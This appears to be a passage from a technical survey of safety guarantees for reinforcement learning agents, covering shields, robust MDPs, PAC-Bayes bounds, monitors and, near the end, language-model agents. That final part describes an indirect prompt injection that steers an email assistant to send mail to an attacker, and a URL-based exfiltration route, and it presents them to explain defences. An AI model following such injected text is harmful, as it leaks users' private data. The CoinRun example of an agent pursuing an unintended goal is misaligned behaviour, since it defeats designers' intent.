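The experiments cover a slippery grid with a pit, a power-management problem in which a battery must not run out, and two drone-delivery tasks. The table shows results for agents that ignore safety, with a risk limit of 20%. Each entry gives the risk with the shield, then the share of the agent's choices that the shield permitted. The δ-shield here adds a fixed amount to the lowest risk instead of multiplying it.

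| Task | Risk without shield | Zero-risk shield | δ-shield | Extended between episodes | Built from recorded runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery grid | 12.5% | 0%, 2% | 12.5%, 74% | 12.5%, 94% | 12.5%, 97% |
| Power management | 47.9% | 0%, 77% | 47.9%, 100% | 6.2%, 87% | 9.7%, 91% |
| Small drone task | 24.0% | 0%, 21% | 24.0%, 100% | 16.0%, 54% | 20.0%, 66% |
| Large drone task | 91.2% | 0%, 16% | 13.9%, 92% | 19.7%, 73% | 20.0%, 74% |

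In two of these four cases, the δ-shield permitted everything and broke the limit. It broke the limit in 12 of the 36 combinations of task, agent and limit that Heck and colleagues tabulate. On the large drone task it kept within the limit and was more permissive than the new shields, but nobody could have relied on it to do so in advance.

The new shields need more data and memory. In most cases they came close to their final permissiveness after 40,000 construction steps, used less than 500 MB and still answered at least 700 queries per second. The largest model had about 87,000 states, which is small for a real robot. All the guarantees assume that the model's probabilities are exactly right.

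### Shields for unknown probabilities

When the transition probabilities are unknown, a shield built on sampled estimates may not be as safe as guaranteed, because the estimates contain errors. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues instead compute an interval for each probability and build a shield that is safe for every combination of values within the intervals.

The shield tracks a violation budget, which is the maximum probability of a future violation that the agent is still allowed. When the agent chooses an action, it also proposes a budget for each possible next state. The shield permits the choice only if the average of these new budgets, weighted by the least favourable probabilities in the intervals, does not exceed the current budget. Each new budget must also be at least as large as an upper bound on the lowest achievable risk in that state, so that the agent always has a permitted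 action.

At the junction with the two pits, a robot with a budget of 0.5 could ask for 1 on the left and 0 on the right, which would allow it to drive into the left pit but not the right one. The shield can permit every safe policy without breaking the limit because the agent has to declare its plans for both sides. The dilemma in Heck and colleagues' theorem does not apply here, because the theorem concerns shields that receive only the agent's choice of action.

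Now suppose the robot doesn't know the probability of going left, but has gone left in half of its trials. The shield's Clopper–Pearson method gives a 95% confidence interval for this probability. The last column shows the largest left budget the robot may request if it asks for 0 on the right.

| Trials | Interval for going left | Largest left budget |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.19 to 0.81 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.83 |
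| 10,000 | 0.49 to 0.51 | 0.98 |

More data allow the agent more freedom, and the limit holds at every sample size with the stated confidence. In a larger environment, each interval must be wider for all of them to be correct at once with 95% confidence.

Samples alone cannot show that a transition is impossible. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore assume either that the possible transitions are known or that each has at least a stated minimum probability. Some methods for learning LTL objectives also make the second assumption.

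They tested the method on two versions each of a media-streaming problem, a grid world and a Pacman game, with 10 to 20,000 samples per state-action pair. Shields built on point estimates often earned high rewards but frequently failed to meet the safety threshold at small and moderate sample sizes. The robust shields met it throughout. They earned less with few samples, but as the samples increased, their reward came close to that of a shield built on the true probabilities. In one version of Pacman, the smallest samples left so much uncertainty that no shield could be built.

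The test is weaker evidence than the proof. It used 15 episodes for each of three training runs, or 45 in total, and a policy that fails in 5% of episodes has about a 10% chance of completing all 45 without a failure. The method also needs a simulator that can be started in any state. With 1,000 states and five actions, 20,000 samples per state-action pair would mean 100 million simulated steps.

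### Filters based on barrier functions

A list of permitted actions is impractical if the agent can choose any steering angle or any motor force. Heck and colleagues describe safety filters as the counterpart of shields for continuous control. Many such filters use a barrier function B and keep its value at or below 0. At each step, the filter looks for the action closest to the one the policy proposed that satisfies

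B(next state) ≤ (1 − κ) · B(current state),

where κ is a number above 0 and at most 1. A small κ makes the filter intervene early and gently, while κ = 1 lets the agent go right up to the boundary in one step.

Suppose the corridor robot could choose any step length u. With B(d) = 1 − d and a perfect sensor, the condition becomes u ≤ κ(d − 1). For κ = 0.5, the robot may move at most 1 m when it is 3 m from the wall, and at most 0.5 m when it is 2 m away. If the policy selects a 0.8 m step at 2 m, the filter shortens it to 0.5 m.

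Sensor errors and slipping wheels make the condition stricter. If the reading x can be off by 0.4 m and a step can be 20% longer than intended, the robot needs

1.2u ≤ κ(x − 1.4).

With κ = 1, a step of 1 m requires a reading of at least 2.6 m, the same threshold as the shield's.

For a robot with several motors, the filter has to solve a small optimisation problem at each step. If the motion depends linearly on the motor commands, this is usually a quadratic program, which a computer can solve quickly.

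Finding B is the difficult part. For a car following another, B has to include the braking distance, just as the invariant did. Solving the safety game finds such requirements automatically in a finite model, but in a continuous model somebody has to derive B, or train it and verify the result.

### Recovery policies

Sometimes the safest response takes a series of actions rather than a single replacement action. For example, a submarine running out of oxygen has to travel to the surface. Recovery-based methods therefore train a backup policy whose only aim is to avoid violations. The shield lets the ordinary policy act if the backup policy could still keep the risk low afterwards. Otherwise, the backup policy takes over.

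Goodall and Belardinelli give each step t a risk limit εₜ and require these limits to add up to at most ε. Dividing a 5% total evenly over 200 steps, for example, allows 0.025% per step. This addresses a weakness of δ-shields, which apply the same limit repeatedly without tracking the total risk.

Their theorem states that the agent then violates the property with probability at most ε if the backup policy's own risk from the start is below ε. This condition is too weak. Suppose ε is 10%, divided equally between two steps. The first step has an unavoidable 9% chance of a crash, which exceeds the step limit of 5%, so the backup acts. At the second step, the ordinary policy chooses an action with a 4% risk, which the shield permits although a risk-free action exists. The total risk is 9% + 0.91 × 4%, or about 12.6%. The total risk is at most the backup policy's risk from the start plus the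 sum of the step limits, so the guarantee holds as stated if the backup has no risk.

The method has three modes. The exact mode needs the true transition probabilities and applies from the first training step. The model-based mode estimates the probabilities, and the model-free mode estimates the risk of each action directly. For the model-based mode, the number of visits needed to each pair of state and action is proportional to

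(H/ε′)² · |S| · log(|A||S|/δ),

where H is how far ahead the shield must look, ε′ is the error allowed in the risk estimate, |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and δ limits the chance that the guarantee fails. With H = 20, ε′ = 1%, 100 states, five actions and δ = 5%, this is about 3.7 billion visits, apart from a constant factor. The theorem gives no assurance before then, although the methods did reach the desired safety level in nearly all of the small test environments.

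Goodall and Belardinelli also compared the exact mode with ProbShield, which divides a risk budget among the possible next states. ProbShield loses no reward in theory, but its agent has many more choices to learn. The recovery method earned more on all four tasks, including 26.3 points against 19.0 in a grid world. On one task its measured safety was 95.1%, within the margin of error of the required 96%.

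For video games and camera input, a learned world model replaces the exact model and simulates what would happen if the backup took over. This reduced violations in the submarine game Seaquest, but any guarantee depends on the learned model's accuracy.

### What a shield costs

Every guarantee in this section relies on a model, and a wrong model can make a shield fail completely. Georgescu and colleagues tested this on the mine pump, whose specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together. They trained agents under this assumption and then violated it. Success in the table means satisfying a repaired specification, which requires pumping only when there is no methane.

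| Controller | Success in training | Success after the change | Reward after the change | Actions replaced after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy, no shield | 0% | 0% | −672 | – |
| Learned policy, fixed shield | 100% | 0% | −747 | 40% |
| Learned policy, adaptive shield | 100% | 100% | −765 | 19% |
| Fixed controller from the repaired specification | 100% | 100% | −1,018 | – |

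The adaptive shield, which changes its specification when an assumption fails, kept the success rate at 100% with little loss of reward. The fixed controller was just as safe but earned much less because it couldn't adapt its pumping to the reward. Fixed shields also failed in Seaquest when oxygen ran out twice as fast as their model assumed.

The last column also indicates how much the agents relied on their shields. The fixed shield replaced two in five of its agent's actions. Such a policy may become dangerous if someone removes the shield or installs the policy on another machine without it, so any safety claim has to apply to the policy and shield together.

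Shields also limit what an agent can learn. On the slippery grid, the zero-risk shield permitted only 2% of the choices made by the agent that ignored safety. If the model wrongly classifies a harmless action as dangerous, a shielded agent never collects the data that would reveal the error. Those data have to be collected in a simulator or under supervision.

A safe agent may also fail to finish its task. The corridor robot's shield protects its integrity but makes attacks on its availability easier. An attacker who can shift readings by 0.6 m can stall the original policy at distances of up to 3.1 m. The shield for this attacker requires a reading of at least 2.8 m, so the attacker can stall the shielded robot at any distance below 3.4 m.

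Georgescu and colleagues found a similar problem when they added the requirement that high water must always clear eventually. No controller could guarantee this, because methane might stay in the mine forever, so they had to assume that the mine is repeatedly free of methane for two steps in a row. Even then, their shield only ensures that clearing the water remains possible, and the agent still has to do it.

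### Building a shield with TempestPy

Until recently, anyone who wanted a shield usually had to connect a model checker to the training software by hand. Pranger and Könighofer's TempestPy is a Python library that does this for Gymnasium, a widely used interface for reinforcement learning environments. The engineer's work consists of four steps:

1. Write a model of the environment in the language of the PRISM model checker, keeping only what matters for safety.
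2. State the property, such as the lowest achievable probability of reaching an unsafe state within 15 steps, and a risk threshold, such as 5%. TempestPy calculates the risk of every action in every state once, before training.
3. Write a function that translates each observation into a state of the model.
4. Wrap the environment in a pre-shield or post-shield and train the agent as usual.

An accompanying set of grid worlds, MiniGridSafe, generates the PRISM models automatically, so beginners can skip steps 1 and 3. In one grid world, the agent must cross slippery ground beside lava. Shielded agents with thresholds of 1% and 0.1% learned quickly and had few accidents, while the unshielded agent earned a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava. In another, the agent must avoid an opponent, and the shield assumes the opponent makes the moves that are worst for the agent. The shielded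 agent learned to reach its goal, but the unshielded one never learned to avoid capture reliably.

Pranger and Könighofer write that the shield provably enforces the chosen threshold. The threshold applies to each action separately, so in the example with the two fast routes, a shield with a threshold of 20% would permit both and allow a total risk of 27.1%. If no action meets the threshold, the shield permits the least risky ones, whose risk may be higher. A property limited to 15 steps also misses an accident that is already unavoidable but 20 steps away. An engineer who needs to limit risk over the whole run can set the threshold to zero with no time limit, if some policy achieves zero risk, or use a shield that tracks the total risk.

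TempestPy currently stores every state of the model individually, which restricts it to small state spaces. For environments outside MiniGridSafe, the engineer also has to make sure the PRISM model and the translation function are correct, because TempestPy can't check either against the real world.

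## Extending a guarantee to environments absent from training

The corridor robot's safety proof covers only floors on which a move is exactly 1 m long. If somebody mops the floor and a move covers 1.2 m, the robot may measure its distance from the wall as 2.55 m when it is actually 2.15 m, then move and stop 0.95 m from the wall.

No amount of testing on the dry floor could have revealed this, because the dry-floor data are equally compatible with each move covering 1.2 m on the wet floor and with each covering 1.05 m, in which case the robot would still be safe. Evidence from one set of environments supports a claim about others only if some assumption links them. Researchers mostly use three such assumptions: the new environments come from the same distribution as the tested ones, belong to a known set, or differ from the tested ones by a limited amount.

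### New environments from the same distribution

Suppose a manufacturer plans to install the robot in thousands of corridors, tests it in 300 of them chosen at random, and sees no failures. By the same calculation as for clean test runs, the manufacturer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%.

Each sample is now an environment, so driving 300 times along one corridor would provide no evidence about other corridors. Driving along 300 corridors in a single building, all with the same floor, would provide little more, because the calculation requires independent samples.

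If the manufacturer does one run per corridor, the 1% limits the chance that a single run in a random corridor fails, not the share of corridors in which the robot sometimes fails. A robot that failed once in 1,000 runs in every corridor would have a 74% chance of passing all 300 tests.

### PAC-Bayes bounds

The 300 test corridors must not include any that the robot trained in, because a policy may do well in its training corridors by adapting to their peculiarities. PAC-Bayes bounds, by contrast, allow the same data to be used for training and for the guarantee.

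PAC-Bayes bounds apply to randomised policies. Before seeing the data, the engineer chooses a probability distribution over the network's weights, called the prior μ. Training turns it into another distribution, the posterior ρ, and the deployed agent draws its weights from ρ. The further training moves the distribution from the prior, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(ρ‖μ), the weaker the guarantee.

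One standard version appears in the work of Tasdighi, Haussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Actor-Critics with Tight Risk Certificates*. For N independent examples without a failure, it becomes

−ln(1 − p) ≤ (KL(ρ‖μ) + ln(2√N / δ)) / N,

where p is the true failure rate, averaged over policies drawn from ρ, and 1 − δ is the confidence. With 300 corridors, a divergence of 10 and δ = 5%, p is at most 5.4%. A separate test in 300 fresh corridors would give 1%, but those corridors would then be unavailable for training.

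Such a bound extends only to new examples of the kind it was computed from. If each example is a corridor, the guarantee covers new corridors, but if each example is a run in one corridor, it covers only further runs there. Much recent work on PAC-Bayes for reinforcement learning is of the second type, although its titles refer to generalisation.

The algorithm PB-SAC is one case. Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues (2026), in *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies*, start from the problem that successive steps of a run depend on each other, so bounds for independent data don't apply. They prove that, with confidence 1 − δ, the true expected return is at least the estimated return minus

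√[ R²(1 − γ²ᴴ) / (T(1 − γ²)) · τ · (KL(ρ‖μ) + ln(√2 / δ)) ].

T is the number of runs, H is the length of each run, and rewards lie between 0 and R. The mixing time τ is the number of steps after which the agent's starting state has almost no influence on its current state.

Suppose R = 1, γ = 0.99, δ = 5% and the divergence is 10, with 1,000 long runs. On a scale from 0 to 100, the true return is at most 2.6 below the estimate if τ is 10, and at most 26 below if τ is 1,000. The amount of data needed under the new bound grows with 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 for γ = 0.99, whereas in earlier bounds it grew with 1/(1 − γ)⁴, which is 100 million.

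PB-SAC uses this bound during training. It extends soft actor-critic (SAC), a common algorithm for continuous control that trains a policy and a "critic" network that estimates the value of actions. Every 20,000 steps, PB-SAC collects fresh runs, estimates how policies drawn from the posterior would have performed in them, and adjusts the posterior to improve the guaranteed return. It then retrains the critic on 256 sampled policies, because without this step the agent's performance dropped sharply after each adjustment. On four simulated robots, PB-SAC earned about as much reward as SAC, and the guaranteed return rose during training.

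The guarantee depends on τ, which is unknown. Zitouni and colleagues estimate it from how quickly successive rewards become uncorrelated. An overestimate only loosens the bound, but an underestimate makes it tighter than is justified. They therefore take the largest of several estimates, which reduces this risk but does not remove it. The certificate covers policies drawn from the posterior on average, so it gives no guarantee if an engineer deploys only the policy at the posterior's centre. Each certificate also has its own chance δ of being wrong, so the last of 50 certificates is less trustworthy if someone chose it because it was the best.

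Tasdighi and colleagues certify a policy after training. They freeze it, record 100 episodes, and train a second network to predict the policy's return. Their bound limits the error of these predictions. To tighten it, they divide the data into up to six parts and use the result from each part as the prior for the next. On a simulated humanoid, this gave a bound about as tight as simpler methods gave with twice the data. For well-trained policies, the correlation between the bounds and the errors in 100 further episodes was above 0.9 in almost all environments.

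A small prediction error shows that the return is predictable, but the return may still be low. Steps within an episode are also correlated. Tasdighi and colleagues thin the data to reduce this correlation, but the theorem requires full independence. Neither this certificate nor PB-SAC's would apply to the corridor robot on a freshly mopped floor.

### Sampling environments that are themselves unknown

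A guarantee for new environments is harder to obtain when nobody knows the transition probabilities even in the sampled environments. *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2024) gives the example of a drone that must reach a target without hitting obstacles. The wind changes from day to day, and each kind of wind produces an MDP with different transition probabilities. The engineer has sampled only some of the possible winds and seen only a limited number of flights in each.

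Their method combines the two kinds of uncertainty as follows:

1. Draw environments at random and divide them into a training group and a verification group.
2. Train a policy on the training group by any method.
3. Record runs in each verification environment and calculate a confidence interval for every transition probability.
4. For each of these environments, compute the policy's performance under the least favourable probabilities within the intervals. This gives a lower bound on its true performance there.
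5. Take the smallest of these lower bounds as the guaranteed level, and bound the probability that a new environment falls below it.

Step 5 uses scenario optimisation, a theory about how often a solution that meets a sample of random requirements will violate a new one. Each environment adds the requirement that the guaranteed level must not exceed the policy's performance there. If the policy's performance in 300 environments were known exactly, the probability of its performance in a new environment falling below the lowest of the 300 would be at most 1.5% with 99% confidence, because 0.985³⁰⁰ is about 1%.

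The lower bounds from step 4 can be wrong, however. Schnitzer and colleagues make each one correct with 99.99% confidence, but the chance that all 300 are correct is then only about 97%, below the 99% they want. Their theorem therefore allows for a few incorrect bounds and assumes the worst about which environments these belong to, which raises the limit on the risk from 1.5% to 2.7%.

The table gives results for three of their six tasks. Performance is the probability of completing the task safely.

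| Task | Lowest true performance in the sample | Guaranteed level | Limit on the share of new environments below it | Share below it among 1,000 new environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone in wind | 0.711 | 0.710 | 2.7% | 0.3% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 0.595 | 0.590 | 2.7% | 0.4% |
| Semi-autonomous vehicle | 0.785 | 0.777 | 2.7% | 0.4% |

The guaranteed levels are close to the true ones, which the algorithm never had access to. An engineer who finds a level too low can raise it by leaving out the worst environments, but must accept a higher risk that a new environment falls below it. When Schnitzer and colleagues left out the ten worst, the limit on this risk rose to 7.5%. For the drone, 5.7% of new environments fell below the higher level, so the limit was not very loose.

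Under the guarantee, the drone's chance of success is at least 0.71 on at least 97.3% of new days, so it may still fail in up to 29% of flights on those days. For one flight on a random new day, the chance of success is therefore at least 0.973 × 0.71, or about 69%.

The method used up to a million runs in each sampled environment, which is practical only in simulation. Schnitzer and colleagues compare sampling an environment to taking the drone outside on a new day. Sampling the 300 verification environments this way would take 300 days, and the samples would not be independent because consecutive days often have similar weather. The main form of the method also assumes that the engineer knows which transitions are possible, an assumption that robust shields may also require.

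### Environments in a known set

An engineer who can list the possible environments doesn't need to know how likely each one is. A robust MDP replaces each transition distribution with a set of possible distributions, and the aim is a policy whose worst-case value over these sets is as high as possible. An interval MDP is a robust MDP in which each transition probability has a lower and an upper limit. Its best worst-case value satisfies

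V(s) = maxₐ min_P [R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′) V(s′)],

where P can be any distribution within the limits for state s and action a, and the sum runs over the next states s′. Applying the equation repeatedly solves it, as in an ordinary MDP.

Evaluating a fixed policy requires only the minimum. The delivery robot with a 40% chance of delivering and a 1% chance of crashing at each step had a total crash risk of about 2.4%. Suppose that on other roads the chance of delivering at each step is between 35% and 45%, and the chance of crashing is between 0.5% and 2%. The worst combination is 35% and 2%, which gives a total crash risk of 0.02/(0.35 + 0.02), or about 5.4%. This limit holds for every road in the set, even if an attacker picks the road.

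A robust policy usually earns less reward in ordinary conditions. To be safe with moves of up to 1.2 m, the corridor robot must raise its threshold from 2.5 m to 2.6 m. On a dry floor with accurate readings and evenly spread starting distances, it then stops 0.1 m earlier on average. To be safe with moves of up to 2 m, as on ice, it needs a threshold of 3.4 m and stops 0.9 m earlier. At one point per metre, the robot loses an average of 0.9 points per run on a dry floor to protect against ice it may never encounter. Similarly, the drone in Schnitzer and colleagues' example may take a long detour on a calm day because the short route is dangerous in strong wind.

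Intervals can also overstate risk, because each transition takes its worst value independently of the others. Suppose a drone must fly through two gaps. It has a 20% chance of crashing at the first gap only in a west wind, and the same chance at the second only in an east wind. The wind is constant during a flight, so the risk is never more than 20%. But an interval MDP allows a west wind at the first gap and an east wind at the second, which gives a worst-case risk of 36%.

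One could avoid this by treating each wind as a separate, complete environment. Schnitzer and colleagues point out that finding the best memoryless policy is then NP-hard, even for two fully known environments. The best policy may also need memory, because the drone's drift at the first gap indicates which wind it will face at the second.

### Limits on how far the distribution shifts

A guarantee may still be possible for new environments that are neither from the old distribution nor confined to a known set, provided the distribution has changed by a limited amount. Suppose tests have shown a failure rate below 1%, and no environment becomes more than ten times as likely after deployment. The environments in which the policy fails then become at most ten times as likely in total, so the failure rate stays below 10%. To guarantee a rate below 1% after such a shift, the tests must show a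 rate below 0.1%, which takes about 3,000 test environments without a failure instead of 300.

A similar ratio appears in the theory of learning from a fixed batch of data. Steier describes the concentrability coefficient, which measures how well the data cover the states that a new policy would visit. A larger coefficient means that learning a good policy takes more data. If it is infinite, no amount of data is enough without further assumptions.

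The ratio is infinite if the new environments can include something that was impossible in the tested ones. This happens, for example, if every tested floor was dry and 5% of the new ones are wet. The total variation distance can still give a useful bound. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event, and the failure rate can rise by at most this amount. In this example the distance is 5%, so the failure rate is below 6%. But if every new floor is wet, the distance is 100% and the bound is useless.

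Small changes in the dynamics can also accumulate over a run. If each transition becomes at most 10% more likely, a particular run of 100 steps can become 1.1¹⁰⁰, or almost 14,000, times as likely. The bound grows more slowly when the change is measured in total variation, where a change of 0.1% per step adds at most 10 percentage points to the failure rate over 100 steps. The bounds for latent models don't allow for any shift, because they are averages over the states that the agent visits in its original environment.

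Justifying the limit is the difficult part, because data from the old environments can't show how different the new ones will be. The engineer needs either some data from the new environments or an argument that they can't differ by more than the limit. Neither is likely to work against an attacker who chooses the environment. If the robot fails in 1% of corridors, the attacker can choose one of those every time and raise the failure rate from 1% to 100%.

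### Agreement between independently trained policies

Amir, Maayan and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying the Generalization of Deep Learning to Out-of-Distribution Domains*, use a neural-network verifier to choose among several policies before anyone has tested them in new conditions. They train the same network many times with different random seeds. Their hypothesis is that good policies resemble each other on unfamiliar inputs, while bad ones go wrong in different ways. The engineer specifies a new range of inputs, and the method then looks for policies that agree throughout it:

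1. Join two policies into one network that gives both the same input.
2. Ask the verifier whether any input in the new range makes their outputs differ by at least α. If the answer is yes, try a larger α, and if it is no, try a smaller one. Repeat until the largest possible difference is known to the desired accuracy.
3. Do this for every pair, and give each policy a score equal to its average largest difference from the others.
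4. Remove the quarter of policies with the highest scores, recalculate the remaining scores, and repeat until they are nearly equal.

For example, if the maximum difference is 1 between policies A and B, 5 between A and C, and 6 between B and C, then A, B and C score 3, 3.5 and 5.5, so C is removed first. If no difference can exceed 8, ten queries are enough to determine each pair's maximum difference to within 0.01.

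Amir and colleagues tested this on three control tasks, using 16 policies per task that all did well under training conditions. For CartPole, they extended the platform from 2.4 to 10 units on either side of the centre. In the hill-climbing task Mountain Car, they moved the goal further up and started the car moving fast in the wrong direction. The third task used Aurora, a program that controls how fast a computer sends data over the internet. Training used starting rates of up to 1.5 times the connection's capacity, and the test used rates of up to 8 times.

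| Task | Policies that failed in the new conditions | Failing policies removed | Good policies kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 11 of 16 | 11 | 3 of 5 |
| Mountain Car | 4 of 16 | 4 | 5 of 12 |
| Aurora | 9 of 16 | 9 | 3 of 7 |

The method removed every failing policy, along with more than half of the good ones. This result is unlikely to be chance. Three CartPole policies picked at random would all be good only 1.8% of the time. The corresponding figures are 18% for Mountain Car and 6% for Aurora, so the chance of succeeding on all three tasks by luck is about 1 in 5,000. The CartPole result is the most striking because most of the policies there were bad. The method could still work because the bad policies disagreed with each other. Among the CartPole policies it removed, pairs of bad ones differed by 8.4 on average and pairs of good ones by 4.

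The verifier took a lot of computing time. Aurora alone required 24,000 queries, of which 12 were still unfinished after 12 hours. Amir and colleagues therefore tried to estimate the largest disagreements with less computation. A gradient-based search left failing policies in the final selection for both CartPole and Mountain Car. Sampling 1,000 random inputs led to the same three CartPole policies as the verifier, but sometimes left failing policies in the selection for the other two tasks.

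The verifier proves how much two policies can differ on any input in the range, however likely that input is. But Amir and colleagues state that their method can't guarantee that the selected policies are correct or will generalise. On CartPole and Mountain Car, the measure of disagreement leaves out inputs for which one policy pushes left and the other right, so two policies with a low disagreement score can still push in opposite directions.

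Policies trained on the same data can share an error. Sixteen corridor policies trained on dry floors might all learn to move at readings above 2.5 m. They would agree perfectly and all break the rule on a wet floor. The method could not detect this, because it compares outputs for given inputs and contains no model of the environment. A wet floor produces the same readings as a dry one and changes only what happens after the robot moves. The method can also discard a policy that solves the task in an unusual but equally good way, because it assumes there is only one good solution.

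### When the skill carries over and the aim does not

The CartPole policies that failed on the longer platform had lost their skill. In goal misgeneralisation, by contrast, the agent remains competent in the new environment but pursues a goal its designers did not intend.

The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When researchers placed it elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully but often ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

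In LTL, the intended property is F coin ("eventually reach the coin"), but the agent's behaviour fits F end ("eventually reach the end"). In every training level, exactly the same runs satisfy both formulas, so a policy that pursues either one earns the same reward. A proof that the agent always reaches the coin in those levels would be correct, and so would a statistical guarantee for new levels from the same distribution.

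Limits on the shift don't help here, because levels with the coin elsewhere never occurred in training, so the ratio is infinite. Comparing policies could even be harmful. If 15 of 16 agents have learned to run to the right and one has learned to look for the coin, Amir and colleagues' method would probably remove the one with the intended goal, because it is the outlier.

A more useful precaution is to include environments in which the possible aims lead to different behaviour. If 1% of levels had the coin in an unusual place, a random sample of 300 levels would include at least one of them with a probability of about 95%. But somebody first has to realise that the coin's position might matter. The tester also has to check whether the agent collects the coin, because an agent that runs past it without touching an obstacle still satisfies "always avoid obstacles" and would pass a test of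 safety alone.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs at run time

When engineers can't anticipate every new situation, they can give the agent a monitor that flags unfamiliar ones. Samaddar, Potteiger and Koutsoukos (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents*, designed one for an agent that defends a simulated company network against an intruder. The monitor learns from recorded training runs how likely each next state is, given the current state and action. During operation, it flags any transition whose learned probability is below a threshold, so that human experts can take over. For example, if the agent has trained only against attempts to overload the network, the monitor could alert the experts when an intruder breaks into a server instead.

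A lower threshold causes fewer interruptions but misses more real changes. If an action has 2,000 equally likely outcomes, each has a probability of 0.05%, so a threshold of 0.1% would flag all of them although none is unusual. Even a false-alarm rate of 1% per step would interrupt 63% of 100-step runs.

A monitor that checks transitions can also raise the alarm only after the transition has happened. On the wet floor, a corridor robot that starts 3.35 m from the wall moves to 2.15 m and may then move to 0.95 m, so the monitor has only one move from which to detect the problem. The sensor can be off by 0.4 m both before and after that move. A dry move of 1 m can therefore measure anywhere from 0.2 to 1.8 m, and a wet move of 1.2 m anywhere from 0.4 to 2 m, so most wet moves are indistinguishable from dry ones. If an attacker controls the sensor errors, the monitor is guaranteed to detect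 the wet floor only after nine moves.

Samaddar and colleagues also describe a method by Farid and colleagues that combines detection with PAC-Bayes. It trains a robot with a guaranteed level of performance on the training distribution and treats a violation of that level as evidence that the distribution has changed. For example, if the guarantee limits the failure rate to 10%, the chance of the robot failing in three of five new environments without a shift is less than 1%. This kind of monitor does not respond to harmless changes, such as new wallpaper, but it needs some failures before it can detect a harmful one.

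Neither kind of monitor is likely to detect in time that an agent is pursuing the wrong goal. When the coin in a CoinRun level is moved, each step to the right still looks much like the steps in training. An attacker who knows how the monitor works can also keep false readings within the familiar range, like the 2.55 m reading on the wet floor.

A monitor therefore adds a guarantee only if two further conditions hold. First, there must be a limit on how often it misses a dangerous change, and establishing that limit again requires a sample of such changes or an assumption about them. Second, a safe response must still be available when the alarm goes off. The corridor robot can stand still, but an aircraft can't, and a human expert may need longer to take over than the situation allows.

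## Guarantees for language-model agents trained by reinforcement learning

A language-model agent is a policy that observes the text so far and chooses what to write next. It can write a tool call, which is a request for ordinary software to do something, such as send an email. Nearly every email or web page the agent reads and acts on is new to it. Developers now train many of these agents partly by reinforcement learning. The general form of a guarantee applies to them unchanged, but most methods for proving one do not.

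### Why the methods for small controllers stop working

The first obstacle is size. Language models are transformers with billions of parameters, while the tool that won the 2026 verification contest left many queries undecided even for transformers with at most 76,000 parameters.

Attention layers, which let each word draw on the words before it, make this worse. They multiply numbers that both depend on the input, which loosens the computed bounds. For example, if x lies between −1 and 1, interval arithmetic puts x · x between −1 and 1, although x · x can't be negative. This looseness builds up from layer to layer.

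Text also has no obvious perturbation budget. A sensor error of 0.1 m is small, but adding the word "not" can reverse an instruction, and an attacker who sends an email can write anything. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words and pieces of words), there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible 20-token messages.

A closed-loop proof would need a model of how people and websites respond to the agent, which nobody has. It would also need a precisely defined property to prove, and nobody has a definition of "harmless" that a program could evaluate.

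Researchers have therefore looked instead at proving properties of the software that carries out the agent's requests, or at checking each of the agent's outputs before anyone uses it.

### Monitors, capabilities and labels

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who asks an assistant to summarise her recent emails about Project X and send the summary to her manager. One of the emails contains an indirect prompt injection, an instruction to send the top email in her mailbox to attacker@evil.com. The language model receives the request and the emails as one stream of text and may follow either. The property to guarantee is that untrusted text never determines the recipient.

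A reference monitor is a component that every request must pass through. The agent must be unable to bypass or alter it, and it should be small enough for people to check thoroughly. It resembles a shield, but it checks requests against a list of permissions instead of using a model to predict what will happen next. In the email task, the monitor could be set to forward only emails addressed to the manager, so that no email could go to anyone else, whatever the language model writes.

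The argument fails if the agent has another way to send data out. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives the example of an agent that can also fetch web pages. An injected instruction tells the agent to fetch a URL on the attacker's site that ends with the user's account number, and the attacker reads the number from the request.

Capabilities close such routes by default. A capability is an unforgeable reference to a resource, such as a file or a network connection. Code can use the resource only if it holds the reference, which it can get only from other code. *LACUNA* (2026) traces the idea to Dennis and Van Horn in 1966. In the email task, the agent could receive a function that takes only the message text and sends it to the manager. Without a general email function or a network connection, the agent could not write to anyone else.

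When agents act by writing programs, a compiler can check each program's capabilities before it runs. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) does this for the programming language Scala. The agent can access files, processes and the network only through a single library, and the compiler rejects language features that could hide which capabilities a program uses.

Permissions alone can't allow an agent to send a harmless summary to an address while blocking it from sending a stolen password there. Information-flow control therefore gives each value an integrity label, which records whether it is trusted, and a confidentiality label, which records who may read it. When a program combines two values, the result inherits the restrictions of both. For example, if A, B and C may read one email and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a summary of both. If either email is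 untrusted, so is the summary.

### Noninterference

The strongest property that labels can enforce is noninterference. For secrets, it requires that any two runs that differ only in the secret inputs look the same to an outside observer. For integrity, it requires that two runs that differ only in the untrusted inputs agree on everything labelled trusted. In the email task this becomes

recipient(q, u) = recipient(q, u′) for all untrusted texts u and u′,

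where q is the user's request. The proof can be very short. If the code that selects the recipient reads only q and a trusted address book, changing u can't affect the result. Neither the size of the language model nor the 10¹⁰⁰ possible messages matter, because the argument never looks inside the model.

Language models answer at random, so two runs on identical inputs may differ. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, therefore compare the probabilities of the possible results. Under their theorem, hidden inputs can change the probabilities of visible results only by affecting whether a program finishes, and the size of that change is limited. For example, if the program fails to finish 2% of the time on one input and 4% on the other, no visible result can differ in probability by more than 3 percentage points. The theorem covers every program in a small language they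 designed for agents, including programs the language model writes during the run, and a computer has checked the proof.

Noninterference is often too strict. Dongol gives the example of a calendar assistant that shares its user's free times with anyone who requests a meeting. The reply depends on private data by design, so the assistant violates noninterference.

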